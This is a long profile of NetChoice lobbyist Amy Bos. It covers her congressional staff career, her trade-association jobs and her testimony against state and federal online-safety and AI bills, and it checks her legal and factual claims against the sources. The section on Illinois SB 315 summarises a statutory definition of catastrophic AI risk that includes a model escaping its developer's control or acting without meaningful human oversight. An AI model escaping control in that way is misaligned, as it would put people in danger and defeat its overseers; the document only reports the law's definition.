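# Amy Bos of NetChoice: career and work in state and federal advocacy

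## From Congress to NetChoice: education, jobs and titles

Amy Bos is an American lobbyist and Vice President of Government Affairs at NetChoice, a Washington trade association that represents the shared interests of internet companies to lawmakers, courts and the public. She spent about 16 years as an aide to two Republican members of the House of Representatives, then worked for two other trade associations, one for real-estate agents and one for technology firms. At NetChoice, she signs much of the testimony asking state legislatures to reject bills on children's online safety and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

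### What NetChoice is

NetChoice began in March 2001. Its *About Us* traces the association to a coalition of online businesses that faced barriers to selling over the internet, and states its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression". Its early work was mostly about commerce. It signed a brief in the Supreme Court case that ended Michigan's ban on wine shipments from other states, testified against new taxes on travel-booking sites, and sued six states over laws that made distant sellers collect sales tax. It also sued Maine over a law on how minors may use online services and won an injunction, and the state repealed the law in 2010. From 2021 it also fought Florida and Texas in court over laws limiting content moderation (deciding which posts and accounts to remove, rank or label).

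Much of this relates to Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If someone defames you on a forum, you can generally sue the person who wrote the post but not the forum. Chris Cox, the former California congressman who wrote the law with Ron Wyden, sits on NetChoice's board.

NetChoice took in $22.6 million in 2024 and spent $21.5 million. Its members in January 2026 included Amazon, Meta, Netflix, Snap and X, as well as companies not usually thought of as "Big Tech", such as Duolingo, Lyft and JP Morgan Chase. Google's sister companies Waymo and Wing were also members, and The New York Times' *The Tech Lobbying Group Helping to Broaden the First Amendment’s Reach* listed Google itself and Meta among NetChoice's backers. TikTok joined in 2019 and left in May 2024. Two people told Politico that the office of Steve Scalise, the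 House majority leader, had pressed NetChoice to drop TikTok.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was on NetChoice's January 2026 member list. Amazon and Meta also build AI models. So when Bos testifies against a bill that would impose duties on AI developers, some of the companies it would cover help fund her employer.

### From staff assistant to legislative director

Bos has a BA from Hope College, a liberal arts college in Holland, Michigan, according to *Amy Bos*, her biography on NetChoice's website. NetChoice gives neither her subject nor her year of graduation. Holland was then in the district of Pete Hoekstra, a Republican congressman, and she first appears on the House payroll in his office.

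LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, publishes the payroll of Rep. Pete Hoekstra's office by quarter, which is better evidence for Amy Bos's early years than any biography. She is not on the list for the first three months of 2003, but a Lisa M. Bos is, until the end of January, which could confuse anyone searching by surname. By the last quarter of 2004, Amy Bos is listed as a staff assistant, usually an entry-level job that involves answering many phone calls and receiving visitors. LegiStorm's *Former Rep. Pete Hoekstra (R-Michigan, 2nd)*, which covers July to September 2006, lists her as a legislative correspondent, the aide who drafts replies to constituents' letters about bills.

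She moved to the office of Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, later that year. *Amy Bos*, a biography from her later employer Internet Association, dates the move only to 2006. She was still on Hoekstra's payroll on 30 September, and her name is absent from the spring 2006 list in LegiStorm's *Former Rep. Jim Sensenbrenner (R-Wisconsin, 5th)*, so the move came between October and December. Sensenbrenner was then in his last months as chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and he stayed on the committee afterwards.

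LegiStorm lists Bos as a legislative assistant in the summer of 2007 and still in that job three years later. A legislative assistant covers a set of policy subjects for the member, follows the bills and recommends votes. The legislative director runs the whole legislative staff. Another aide, Douglas Ray, held that post until 21 August 2010, according to LegiStorm's list for that summer. Bos remained a legislative assistant until the end of September, so she became legislative director some time between then and her departure. Neither Internet Association nor NetChoice gives the year.

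According to Internet Association, as director she helped develop the congressman's policy positions and managed the people working on them. Both associations also call her his "Judiciary policy advisor", meaning the aide in a member's own office who prepares him for Judiciary Committee work.

### The subjects she handled

NetChoice and Internet Association both credit her with helping to draft bills on immigration, criminal justice, privacy, copyright and patents. The House Judiciary Committee is responsible for nearly all of these subjects, so an aide who covers Judiciary issues handles them all.

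Sensenbrenner's own bills give some idea of what the work involved:

- On criminal justice, he and Bobby Scott, a Virginia Democrat, proposed in 2015 to narrow the mandatory minimum sentences for federal drug crimes.
- On privacy, he was the lead House sponsor of the USA FREEDOM Act, the 2015 law that ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Privacy here meant protection from the government. At NetChoice, she would mostly be dealing with the data that companies hold.
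- On copyright, he introduced a bill in 2017 for a public database of music rights, so that a bar or restaurant could find out whom it had to pay for a song.

Immigration bills in those years dealt with visas, border enforcement and the status of people in the country illegally. The patent reform debate was largely about lawsuits from firms that own patents but make no products. None of Bos's biographies links her to a particular bill, so this is evidence only of the subjects she dealt with. "Drafting" in the House is split between attorneys in the Office of the Legislative Counsel, who turn proposals into statutory language, and members' aides, who need not be lawyers and who work out what a bill should do and who will support it.

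Sensenbrenner's work overlapped with NetChoice's well before NetChoice hired Bos. In 2017 he introduced H.R. 2887, which would have stopped states from taxing or regulating businesses with no physical presence in the state. NetChoice's lawsuits over sales tax on remote sellers concerned the same issue. It is unclear whether Bos handled the bill for him.

### The House investigation of digital markets

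According to the Internet Association biography, she worked extensively on antitrust, the law against monopolies and restraints on competition, in her last year in Congress and was a "key advisor" in the Judiciary Committee's investigation of digital markets. NetChoice leaves this out of its biography of her.

The committee opened the investigation in June 2019. It examined whether Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had used their control of online shopping, app stores, social networking and search to shut out rivals, and whether existing antitrust law could address this. The antitrust subcommittee ran the investigation, with David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat, as chairman and Sensenbrenner as the senior Republican. It held its first hearings that summer, sent the four companies long requests for documents in September, and questioned their chief executives in July 2020. In October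 2020 the Democratic staff published a report of about 450 pages, which found that all four companies had abused their power and proposed breaking up parts of their businesses.

Bos very plausibly advised on the inquiry, since the subcommittee's senior Republican would naturally turn to his own legislative director, who also had the Judiciary brief. Whether she was a "key advisor" is harder to judge, because that description comes only from an employer introducing its own lobbyist. Two facts suggest reading it modestly. First, she worked for the minority on an inquiry that the majority controlled. *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer*, Tech Policy Press' interview with Anna Lenhart, who worked for the subcommittee itself, describes the investigations and bills of those years as led by Democrats. Second, Bos left in January 2020, about seven months into the sixteen-month inquiry, after the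 first hearings and document requests but well before the chief executives testified or the report appeared.

CNS Maryland's *Congressional Travel Explorer*, a database of trips by members of Congress and their staff, lists eight trips under Bos's name in Sensenbrenner's office between 2014 and 2019. The last was in October 2019, so she had not left the office before then.

Her later employers had a stake in the inquiry. Internet Association's members included Amazon, Facebook and Google, though not Apple. NetChoice's members include Amazon and Meta (Facebook's parent company), and Google has been a backer. Carl Szabo, then NetChoice's vice president and general counsel, testified before the subcommittee in July 2019, while Bos was on Sensenbrenner's staff.

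The order of her jobs does not establish a motive. Her first employer after Congress was the National Association of Realtors, which represented none of the four companies. *Realtors close on longtime GOP aide* (Hetrick, 2020) notes that Sensenbrenner was retiring at the end of that term. Everyone on his staff therefore had to find other work within the year.

### Three trade associations in two years

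Bos joined the Realtors, an association that represents real-estate agents, in January 2020. According to Hetrick, it spent $41 million on federal lobbying in 2019, and only two organisations spent more. Hetrick, writing that month, gave her title as "federal technology-policy representative", while Internet Association later gave it as "Federal Technology Policy Director". She worked on digital privacy, copyright and other technology questions, so she kept part of her old portfolio.

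From there she went to Internet Association, which technology companies had founded in 2012 to represent them jointly in Washington. She was Director of Federal Government Affairs and, according to NetChoice, led its outreach on online marketplaces and content moderation. Neither association gives her starting date, but it must fall between January 2020 and the end of 2021, when Internet Association closed. Microsoft and Uber had withdrawn in November 2021, and the association announced its closure in December.

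Bos started at NetChoice in January 2022, as NetChoice confirmed when it announced her later promotion. The closure may have forced or at least hurried her move, given the timing, but neither she nor NetChoice has said so.

Her title at NetChoice was Director of State and Federal Affairs. Her earlier work had all been federal, as far as the biographies show. The title appears in VPAP's *NetChoice*, the Virginia Public Access Project's page on the association's lobbyists, beside a registration of 25 May 2023. She also used it to sign her testimony to a Vermont Senate committee on 27 February 2024 (Bos, 2024, *Vermont S289, an act relating to age-appropriate design code*). It was still her title on 29 January 2025, when she spoke on a panel about technology policy in the new Congress (NetChoice, *On the Horizon*).

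Bos was promoted to Vice President of Government Affairs within about the next ten months. An undated NetChoice announcement covered both her promotion and Zach Lilly's to Director of Government Affairs. Steve DelBianco, the association's president, credited both with expanding its presence in Washington and in the states. The latest possible date for her promotion is fairly firm, because her new title was on NetChoice's website by 7 December 2025. She also signed as vice president in *Testimony in Opposition* (Bos, 2026), addressed to a Washington State committee on 15 January 2026.

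The earliest date for the promotion is less certain. Bos (2025), *NetChoice Letter to the Senate Commerce Committee*, was posted on 5 February 2025, and its byline gives her title as vice president. The website probably shows an author's current title on everything she has written, including old letters. If so, the evidence only places the promotion some time in 2025. If the byline instead gives her title at the time, she was promoted in the week after the January panel.

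### Where the biographies differ

In the same announcement, NetChoice credits Bos with "nearly two decades" on Capitol Hill and elsewhere with 16 years. The payroll records fit 16 better. If she joined Hoekstra's office no earlier than April 2003 and left Sensenbrenner's in January 2020, she served at most 16 years and nine months. That agrees with Hetrick's "more than 16 years" and with the 16 given in The Federal Newswire's *Ep. 120*, a podcast on which Bos appeared while she was still a director. An earlier job in another congressional office could explain the larger figure, but none of her biographies mentions one, so "nearly two decades" looks like ordinary press-release rounding.

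Omitting the Realtors job changes the impression of her career more. NetChoice's account and the promotion announcement both go straight from Capitol Hill to Internet Association. A reader who also saw the "key advisor" line would conclude that she left an investigation of Amazon, Facebook and Google directly for a job with their trade association. She did join it within two years, but she first worked for the Realtors, which had no such members. The job may have been left out only because it was short and had little to do with internet companies.

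No biography of Bos lists a law degree or a job as a lawyer. The payroll of Sensenbrenner's office is consistent with this, listing Michael Lenn as counsel and Bos as a legislative assistant in both 2007 and 2010. NetChoice also has a separate general counsel, Bartlett Cleland, and a litigation centre director, Paul Taske. Legislative directors and lobbyists do not need law degrees, but her background is relevant to her testimony, much of which is constitutional argument. When she told Vermont senators in 2024 that their bill violated the First Amendment, she was presenting NetChoice's legal position as its advocate.

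## How she lobbies for NetChoice, and the case against online-safety bills

Bos registered to lobby in Virginia in May 2023, about three weeks after Steve DelBianco. VPAP lists the same subject for both, "legislation relating to consumer privacy, choice and convenience on the internet", which could cover almost anything a member company does. The three bills it lists under NetChoice all concern children. HB 707 and SB 361 added protections for children to Virginia's consumer data law, and both passed. VPAP lists SB 684, an online safety bill, as still in the Senate. NetChoice reported $0 in compensation for Bos. She is an employee, so this presumably means NetChoice attributed none of her salary to Virginia, and the figure doesn't show how much she did there.

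NetChoice files quarterly reports on its federal lobbying. ProPublica's *Lobbying by NetChoice* compiles these reports and names Bos alongside DelBianco, Zach Lilly, Carl Szabo and Chris Cox. The association reported contacts with both houses of Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department. ProPublica does not match bills to individual lobbyists, and much of its list predates her time at NetChoice. One entry is H.R. 2887, a bill on state taxation and regulation sponsored by Sensenbrenner, whom Bos worked for when NetChoice lobbied on it. The list also includes the 2021 antitrust bills that followed the House investigation of digital markets. Some of those bills were still pending when she joined NetChoice.

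Most of Bos's visible work is writing. She sends testimony to state committees, writes to committees of Congress and supplies quotations for press releases. She also speaks on panels and broadcasts. In a 2025 radio interview on Talk 107.3's *Mornings with Brian Haldane*, she argued against a federal bill much as she does in writing. She said it would force people to hand over personal data, and that Congress should instead pass a privacy law, pay for more policing and teach digital literacy.

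### From testimony to lawsuit

Bos often tells legislators that a bill will fail in court. If they pass it anyway, NetChoice may sue. Taske's Litigation Center runs the cases, and outside firms argue many of them. In its review of 2025, NetChoice counted ten new cases, nine against states and one against a federal agency. It has since sued Minnesota a second time. On 13 November 2026, it sued New York over a law that makes websites display state-written warnings (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

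Bos's employer, NetChoice, is often the plaintiff in these cases, which makes the threat of a lawsuit credible but doesn't show that NetChoice would win. Bos also warns that taxpayers will bear the cost of litigation. That cost can include NetChoice's own legal fees, which it asked the court to award in its Ohio case. It is unclear whether Bos has any say in which laws NetChoice challenges.

### The Washington State testimony

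On 15 January 2026 Bos wrote to Washington legislators about a bill on "addictive feeds", roughly meaning feeds that use data about a person's behaviour to choose what to show next. A similar bill had nearly passed the year before. It would have stopped services from giving such feeds to minors, and from sending them notifications at night or during school hours without a parent's consent.

She begins with history. Adults once worried about books, films, rock music and video games, and social media is the latest in the series. The question for her is who decides what a child may see, and her answer is parents. She relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. If a parent tells a concert venue to keep their child out, she writes, the state may enforce that decision. It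 may not bar every child from every concert until a parent gives permission. (The Court used a rock concert for the first half of this comparison and a political rally for the second.)

This argument fits a parental-consent law better than a limit on feeds, because a child who sees posts in chronological order can still read all of them. For feeds, Bos therefore needs her next argument, that choosing and ordering posts is editing, like choosing what goes on a newspaper's front page. If so, a limit on feeds faces strict scrutiny, the hardest US constitutional test for a law restricting speech, which requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Bos says parental controls would restrict speech less.

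She adds that personalised feeds can protect children by filtering out bullying and other harmful posts, while chronological feeds have "no filtering mechanism". The first claim is plausible, but the second overstates the difference, because a service can also remove or hide harmful posts in a chronological feed.

Her privacy argument is about age verification, which requires a service to establish a user's age, for example from an identity document, before giving access. To treat minors differently, a service has to know which users are minors, and it may end up checking adults too. Washington's bill barred other uses of data collected for this purpose, but Bos replies that such a rule does nothing once hackers have the database. This seems to me her strongest practical objection, though it depends on how age is checked. Estimating age from existing account data creates less new risk than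 storing passports.

Her alternatives are digital literacy, transparency and help for parents. She gives no detail on any of them, and proposes no duty on companies.

### Checking the citations

Several details in the Washington testimony are wrong. The heading names a Senate committee, but the greeting addresses a House committee. "Assembly Bill 976" should be Senate Bill 976, the California law that Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again To Block Its Misguided 'Social Media Addiction' Bill* (2024) describes. The Arkansas case, *NetChoice v. Griffin*, is real, and a judge did block that state's law in August 2023. But the Louisiana case Bos cites, *Free Speech Coalition v. Foti*, looks like a mistake, because Charles Foti left office as the state's attorney general in 2008 and his name belongs to an older case about video games. She probably meant *NetChoice v. Murrill*, which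 NetChoice won in December 2025.

Unlike those slips, her account of SB 976 affects the argument, because that law is the closest model for Washington's bill. Bos writes that the court "did not decide on the constitutionality" of its limits on personalised feeds, and that its limits on notifications were "struck down". A district judge blocked the notification limits only provisionally and refused to block the feed limits. NetChoice then won a temporary halt to the whole law, but in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also declined to block the feed limits. It considered the challenge to the age checks premature, and sided with NetChoice only on a rule about hiding "like" counts.

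The testimony did not identify the Ninth Circuit decision as a defeat, though Washington is in that circuit and its legislators were considering the same feed limits. No court had yet issued a final ruling on those limits.

### What recurs in other states

Her other testimonies follow a similar plan. Bos asks the committee to reject the bill, says that NetChoice shares its concern for children, raises constitutional and privacy objections, and ends with alternatives. Some passages reappear almost word for word.

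In *Minnesota HB 2257*, Bos (2024) opposed an age-appropriate design code, a law that sets design and data rules for online services minors are likely to use. NetChoice calls such laws "speech codes". But much of the Minnesota testimony is about anonymous election leaflets and a supposed duty to report people's posts to a "State Board of Elections". Minnesota has no such board; its secretary of state oversees elections. NetChoice probably adapted the text from testimony on an election bill elsewhere.

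A year later, in *Vermont S. 69, an act relating to age-appropriate design code*, Bos (2025) again recommended teaching people to spot deceptive statements about elections, even though the bill was about children's data. She also repeated a slip from Minnesota, writing "clearly unconditional laws" where she must have meant "unconstitutional". Her legal argument was more relevant to the bill this time. She objected that Vermont would be regulating conduct outside its borders and that its rules conflicted with COPPA, the federal law on the data of children under 13.

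*Rhode Island H 7632, Age-Appropriate Design Code* (Bos, 2026) is much more specific. The bill required "reasonable care" to avoid a heightened risk of harm to children, and its definition of harm included "reputational injury". Penalties ran up to $7,500 per affected child for each intentional violation. Bos argues that a company facing these terms would delete lawful posts about mental health or politics because it could not be sure they were safe. This is a serious argument against vague duties, and it applies even if the bill doesn't mention speech.

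Her claim that H 7632 amounts to compulsory age verification is weaker. The duties she discusses apply to "known children", and she says a company can meet them only by finding out which users are children. But if a duty covers only the children a company already knows about, the company could comply more easily by not asking users their age.

On the same day, 8 April 2026, Bos (2026) opposed a much blunter proposal in *Rhode Island HB 7953, the Rhode Island Social Media Regulation Act*. The bill would have barred minors from having social media accounts and let people sue for $2,500 per violation. Her arguments fit this bill well, because enforcement would have involved government identity documents, and even a 16-year-old in a support group for a chronic illness would have lost access, whatever the parents wanted.

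Over two years, in Minnesota, Vermont and the testimony on H 7632, Bos proposed nearly the same alternatives: digital education in schools, laws against AI-generated images of child abuse, and more money for police. Each time she said, without giving a source, that less than 1% of child abuse reports are investigated. This can't be right as written, since US child-protection agencies follow up roughly half the reports they receive. She may have meant tips about online exploitation, for which police resources are much scarcer.

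Minnesota did not enact HF 2257. Vermont enacted S.69 in June 2025, despite her testimony. The outcomes of the Washington bill and the two Rhode Island bills are unclear. If a bill failed, her testimony would be only one possible reason.

### Have the courts been "unambiguous"?

Bos told Washington legislators that the results in court had been "swift and unambiguous", and that such laws are "ultimately invalidated". A Georgia judge counted at least eight other state laws that NetChoice had challenged by 2025, and found that courts had blocked nearly all of them. But many of those orders are preliminary injunctions, which block a law while the case continues and are not final rulings on whether it is valid.

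Recent results are mixed:

- **Virginia:** On 27 February 2026 a judge blocked a law limiting children's social media use to an hour a day unless a parent agrees otherwise, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Jason S. Miyares*. The judge thought NetChoice likely to succeed under the First Amendment.
- **Arkansas:** NetChoice won a permanent injunction against the state's age-verification law, which Arkansas has appealed. It also won a preliminary injunction against a later law, Act 900, as Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas, but faces forever war against age assurance* recounts.
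- **Mississippi:** The Supreme Court let the state enforce its age-verification and parental-consent law in August 2025 while the case went on. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) notes that Justice Brett Kavanaugh nonetheless thought the law likely unconstitutional. Bos left Mississippi off her list five months later.
- **California's design code:** The Ninth Circuit partly reversed NetChoice's win on 12 March 2026, and found that it had not shown the age-estimation rule to be unconstitutional on its face, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026).

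The California ruling came less than four weeks before Bos wrote to Rhode Island about a bill modelled on that design code. She cited the 2023 injunction but left out the new decision, a significant omission. She also cited Ohio as a win, which was accurate in April, but the win lasted only another ten weeks.

Ohio requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. NetChoice sued on 5 January 2024, ten days before the law took effect, and won in the district court. On 18 June 2026, two of the three Sixth Circuit judges in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* voted to reverse that result, for different reasons.

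Judge Eric Clay agreed with NetChoice that strict scrutiny applied, because the law treats sites differently according to their subject matter, but he held that the law met that standard. California's law in *Brown* had blocked a particular kind of content, whereas Ohio's left children free to see any subject once a parent had agreed to the account. Clay also thought Ohio had better evidence. It had findings from the US Surgeon General and others that connected social media with depression and body dysmorphia, while California had relied on flawed studies of tiny effects, such as children making louder noises just after a violent game.

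Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny applied, but didn't decide the question. She voted for Ohio because NetChoice had asked the court to strike down the whole law without doing the work that such a challenge requires. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented and would have held that the law failed strict scrutiny. So the judges split one to one on the question Bos treats as settled, with Batchelder leaving it open.

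Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called the ruling an unusual setback for NetChoice. He mainly objects that *Brown* required a direct causal link between speech and harm, while Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection". I think this criticism is fair. Clay acknowledged that much of the evidence shows only correlation, though he pointed to some experiments suggesting a causal effect.

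Clay and Batchelder also agreed that NetChoice could not assert the rights of its members' young users, because the companies' interests conflict with those of the users. Clay observed that minors' heavy use is profitable for the companies and may also harm the minors. Calvert points out that other courts have let NetChoice argue on users' behalf. Still, the objection is relevant to Bos's testimony, in which she mostly defends children's freedom to read and speak and says much less about what NetChoice's members earn from young users.

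### Design or content?

Supporters of these laws say that they regulate how products work and what companies do with children, not ideas. In the Arkansas appeal, 33 states and the District of Columbia called the state's law a valid response to "predatory business practices", according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Gets Support of 33 States in Social Media Age-Check Row* (2025). After the Ohio ruling, the state's attorney general, Andy Wilson, said that parents, not companies, should have a say in what children see (Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026)). Wilson is appealing to parental authority, which is also Bos's favourite argument, but they disagree about whether requiring consent strengthens that authority or replaces it.

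The design argument is strongest for features such as night-time notifications and endless scroll, which keep people on a service whatever the posts are about. It is harder to apply to feeds. Clay wrote that the tools companies use to select posts are among the features that seem to harm children, but that selecting posts is also the kind of editorial decision the First Amendment protects.

The Supreme Court has not settled this. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression when they follow the platform's own standards, but it expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. A law on "addictive feeds" may cover both kinds, so Bos had some basis for her editorial argument, but not for telling Washington that courts had "consistently held" such limits to strict scrutiny.

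### Two federal bills

The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, raises the same dispute in Congress. The Senate sponsors' version would impose a "duty of care" requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to reduce harms from features such as endless scroll and algorithmic recommendations.

When KOSA's sponsors revised the bill in December 2024, Bos called it "a false promise" in NetChoice's *“New” KOSA, Same Problems*. When they reintroduced it in May 2025, she said in NetChoice's *Congress Must Reject Landmark Censorship Legislation, KOSA* that it "arms bureaucrats with censorship power" and that companies "would need to conduct identity verification". NetChoice still called her a director in May, so she was promoted later in 2025, and the vice president's title on her February letter to the Senate must have been added afterward.

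The identity claim needs qualifying because KOSA's text disclaims any requirement to verify age. Joe Mullin, whose article opposing the bill appears in Techdirt's *kosa* archive, acknowledges this but argues that legal risk would push companies into checking everyone anyway. That prediction is reasonable, and NetChoice's earlier phrase, a "de-facto" mandate, described it better than "would need to". NetChoice also warned of an "Orwellian" council that would dictate what Americans can say online, but the council in the bill is advisory and has no power to do that.

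The House passed its own version in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, as part of a wider package and without the duty of care, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee approved a different version by voice vote on 5 August. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the sponsors again made the duty of care central to their case. The two chambers disagreed over the part that matters most to NetChoice's members.

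Bos was gentler about the Kids Off Social Media Act, which would bar children under 13 from having accounts and restrict recommendation algorithms for those under 17. In NetChoice's *New Senate Bill Has Some Good Ideas*, she credited the bill's sponsors with "very good intentions" and called its screen-time standards for schools "sensible". She again objected that people would have to show identity documents to access lawful speech. Her softer tone may have been tactical, because Ted Cruz, one of the sponsors, chaired the committee considering the bill. The committee approved it in February 2025.

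Technology companies are divided over KOSA. Microsoft, Apple, Snap and X have endorsed it, and X helped negotiate the December 2024 revision that Bos attacked. OpenAI joined them on 13 May 2026, when its vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the bill "a big and important step" (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026)). At least three of these companies, Snap, X and OpenAI, were on the January 2026 member list of NetChoice, which opposes the bill. Several of Bos's testimonies include a disclaimer in a footnote that NetChoice's views are not necessarily those of its members.

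## Her testimony on artificial intelligence bills

Two weeks after endorsing KOSA, OpenAI disagreed with NetChoice again by supporting Illinois's SB 315, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models. In a letter, Bos asked the Illinois House to reject the bill, or at least to remove its main new requirement, a mandatory yearly audit by an outside body. The next day she opposed a second Illinois bill, SB 316, on chatbots that act as companions. In both letters she argues that companies could not comply, rather than making the First Amendment argument that dominates her work on social media.

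### What SB 315 requires

SB 315 became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The Act is mostly about "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight".

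The main duties begin on different dates, which explains why press accounts disagree about when the law takes effect:

- From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must register with the state's emergency management agency and pay fees.
- From 1 January 2028, they must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it.
- Also from 1 January 2028, they must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before this duty begins.

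Frontier developers of any size must publish a report when they release a new model, and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

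Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. California and New York have similar laws, but neither requires an annual audit.

### Are there any auditors?

*Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026) begins with the bill's audit requirement. Bos told the House Executive Committee on 26 May that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" existed to carry it out. She argued that nobody licenses or certifies AI safety auditors, and that the "generally accepted auditing standards" the bill requires them to follow do not exist for frontier models, so a company would risk a penalty for failing to hire auditors who don't exist.

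She correctly wrote that the bill had no licensing scheme and no detailed method, but she was wrong that it set no standards for what an audit should assess. The auditor assesses compliance with one section of the Act, and the Act lists what the report must contain.

That section deals largely with the developer's own promises. Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to adding safeguards if a model scores above a certain level. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test, what it found, and whether the safeguards were in place before release. Accountants already have general standards for checking that a company has complied with specified requirements. They couldn't use those standards to judge whether a biology test was any good, so they would still need technical experts.

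Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, described the audit in these terms to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The audit's narrow scope makes it feasible, but Wisor also saw it as a weakness, because a company could follow its framework faithfully and still release something dangerous.

Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, thought there were enough auditors. He told Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, that small specialist firms were emerging and that the large international accounting firms could also do the work. He did not name any firm that had done such an audit.

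The law firm Latham & Watkins was more cautious, predicting in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the Act's requirements will "constrain the pool of qualified candidates significantly in the short term". Ordinary auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. This supports a weaker version of Bos's claim, that qualified auditors will be scarce at first.

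TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, shared her objection. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This seems a better argument than impossibility, because if nobody certifies auditors, a developer may easily hire one but risks choosing one who is too lenient.

Bos also called the timetable unrealistic, though companies had 19 months before the duty began. An earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, would have started audits in January 2027. Senators delayed the start by a year before the bill reached the House, so the later date was already in place when she wrote. They also added the reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" and the requirement that auditors show competence. The earlier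 draft had required only "best practices".

### A ban that was not in the bill

Bos then criticizes the bill's vague definitions. She writes that SB 315 prohibits deploying a model that would pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and asks how a company could know what is unreasonable: "Is a 0.1% chance reasonable? 0.01%?"

SB 315 contains no such prohibition, either in the engrossed version that the Illinois Senate sent to the House or in the final Act. The prohibition does appear in HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill that Didech had introduced. The "child safety risk" that she criticises for relying on "severe emotional distress" is also in HB 4705. NetChoice probably reused comments on HB 4705 without checking them against SB 315, much as its Minnesota testimony on children's data had included passages about elections.

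Her question would have been a good one to ask about HB 4705. The law often requires people to act reasonably without setting a numerical threshold. Courts work out what that means for drivers or doctors from long experience of accidents, but they have no comparable experience of AI catastrophes. A developer deciding whether to release a model under HB 4705 would therefore have had little guidance.

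SB 315 lets each developer set its own thresholds, so an auditor does not have to decide whether a 0.1% risk is acceptable. The missing standard gives companies a lot of freedom, which is roughly what worries Wisor, though Bos treats the missing standard as a trap for them.

Her reading of the child-safety term is too broad even for HB 4705. She warns that almost any conversation a child found upsetting could create liability, but the bill sets a much higher threshold. It refers to behaviour that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing severe emotional distress.

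Bos asks whether "meaningful human oversight", a phrase in SB 315, would mean that a human has to review every decision or every tenth one. But the phrase is only part of the definition of catastrophic risk, where it helps to identify crimes that a model commits more or less on its own. The Act doesn't require a human to review any particular share of a model's decisions, or an auditor to certify that oversight was "meaningful". The wording could still cause disputes over which risks a framework has to cover. Developers would face the same disputes in California and New York, whose definitions are nearly identical.

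### Costs and startups

Her third argument is economic. She writes that companies would have less money for research if they had to spend it on compliance, and that investors will put less into Illinois companies if they cannot predict the cost. She argues that startups would suffer most and that developers would move to states with clearer rules or none.

The startup claim doesn't match the audit requirement she is criticising, which exempts companies with $500 million or less in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. An exempt company that trains a frontier model may still have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but those duties are lighter. A fast-growing company might have a fair complaint about the 90 days it would get after crossing the threshold, especially if auditors are scarce, but Bos does not raise this.

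Moving out of Illinois would not help a developer much either, because the Act applies to companies that deploy or operate frontier models in the state, wherever their researchers work. To avoid it, a developer would have to stop offering its models to people in Illinois, which is a far bigger step than opening its next office elsewhere.

Bos doesn't estimate what an audit would cost. The maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must be audited. If anything, the penalty looks too small to deter a large developer, though bad publicity may matter more.

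OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both supported the bill, even though it would apply to them. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with US states, praised its "enforceable accountability" on 27 May, when the bill already included the audit. Their support doesn't prove that the audit will work, since large companies may welcome rules they can afford, or want a safety law they can accept before a stricter one arrives. But their support is awkward for Bos, who was warning that the bill would drive away companies like these. OpenAI had been a NetChoice member as recently as January.

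### What happened to the audit

Bos mainly asked the House to reject the bill or "at the very least" delete the audit requirement. She also suggested that Illinois commission an independent study of whether qualified auditors and standards existed, and that any audit requirement take effect only once they did.

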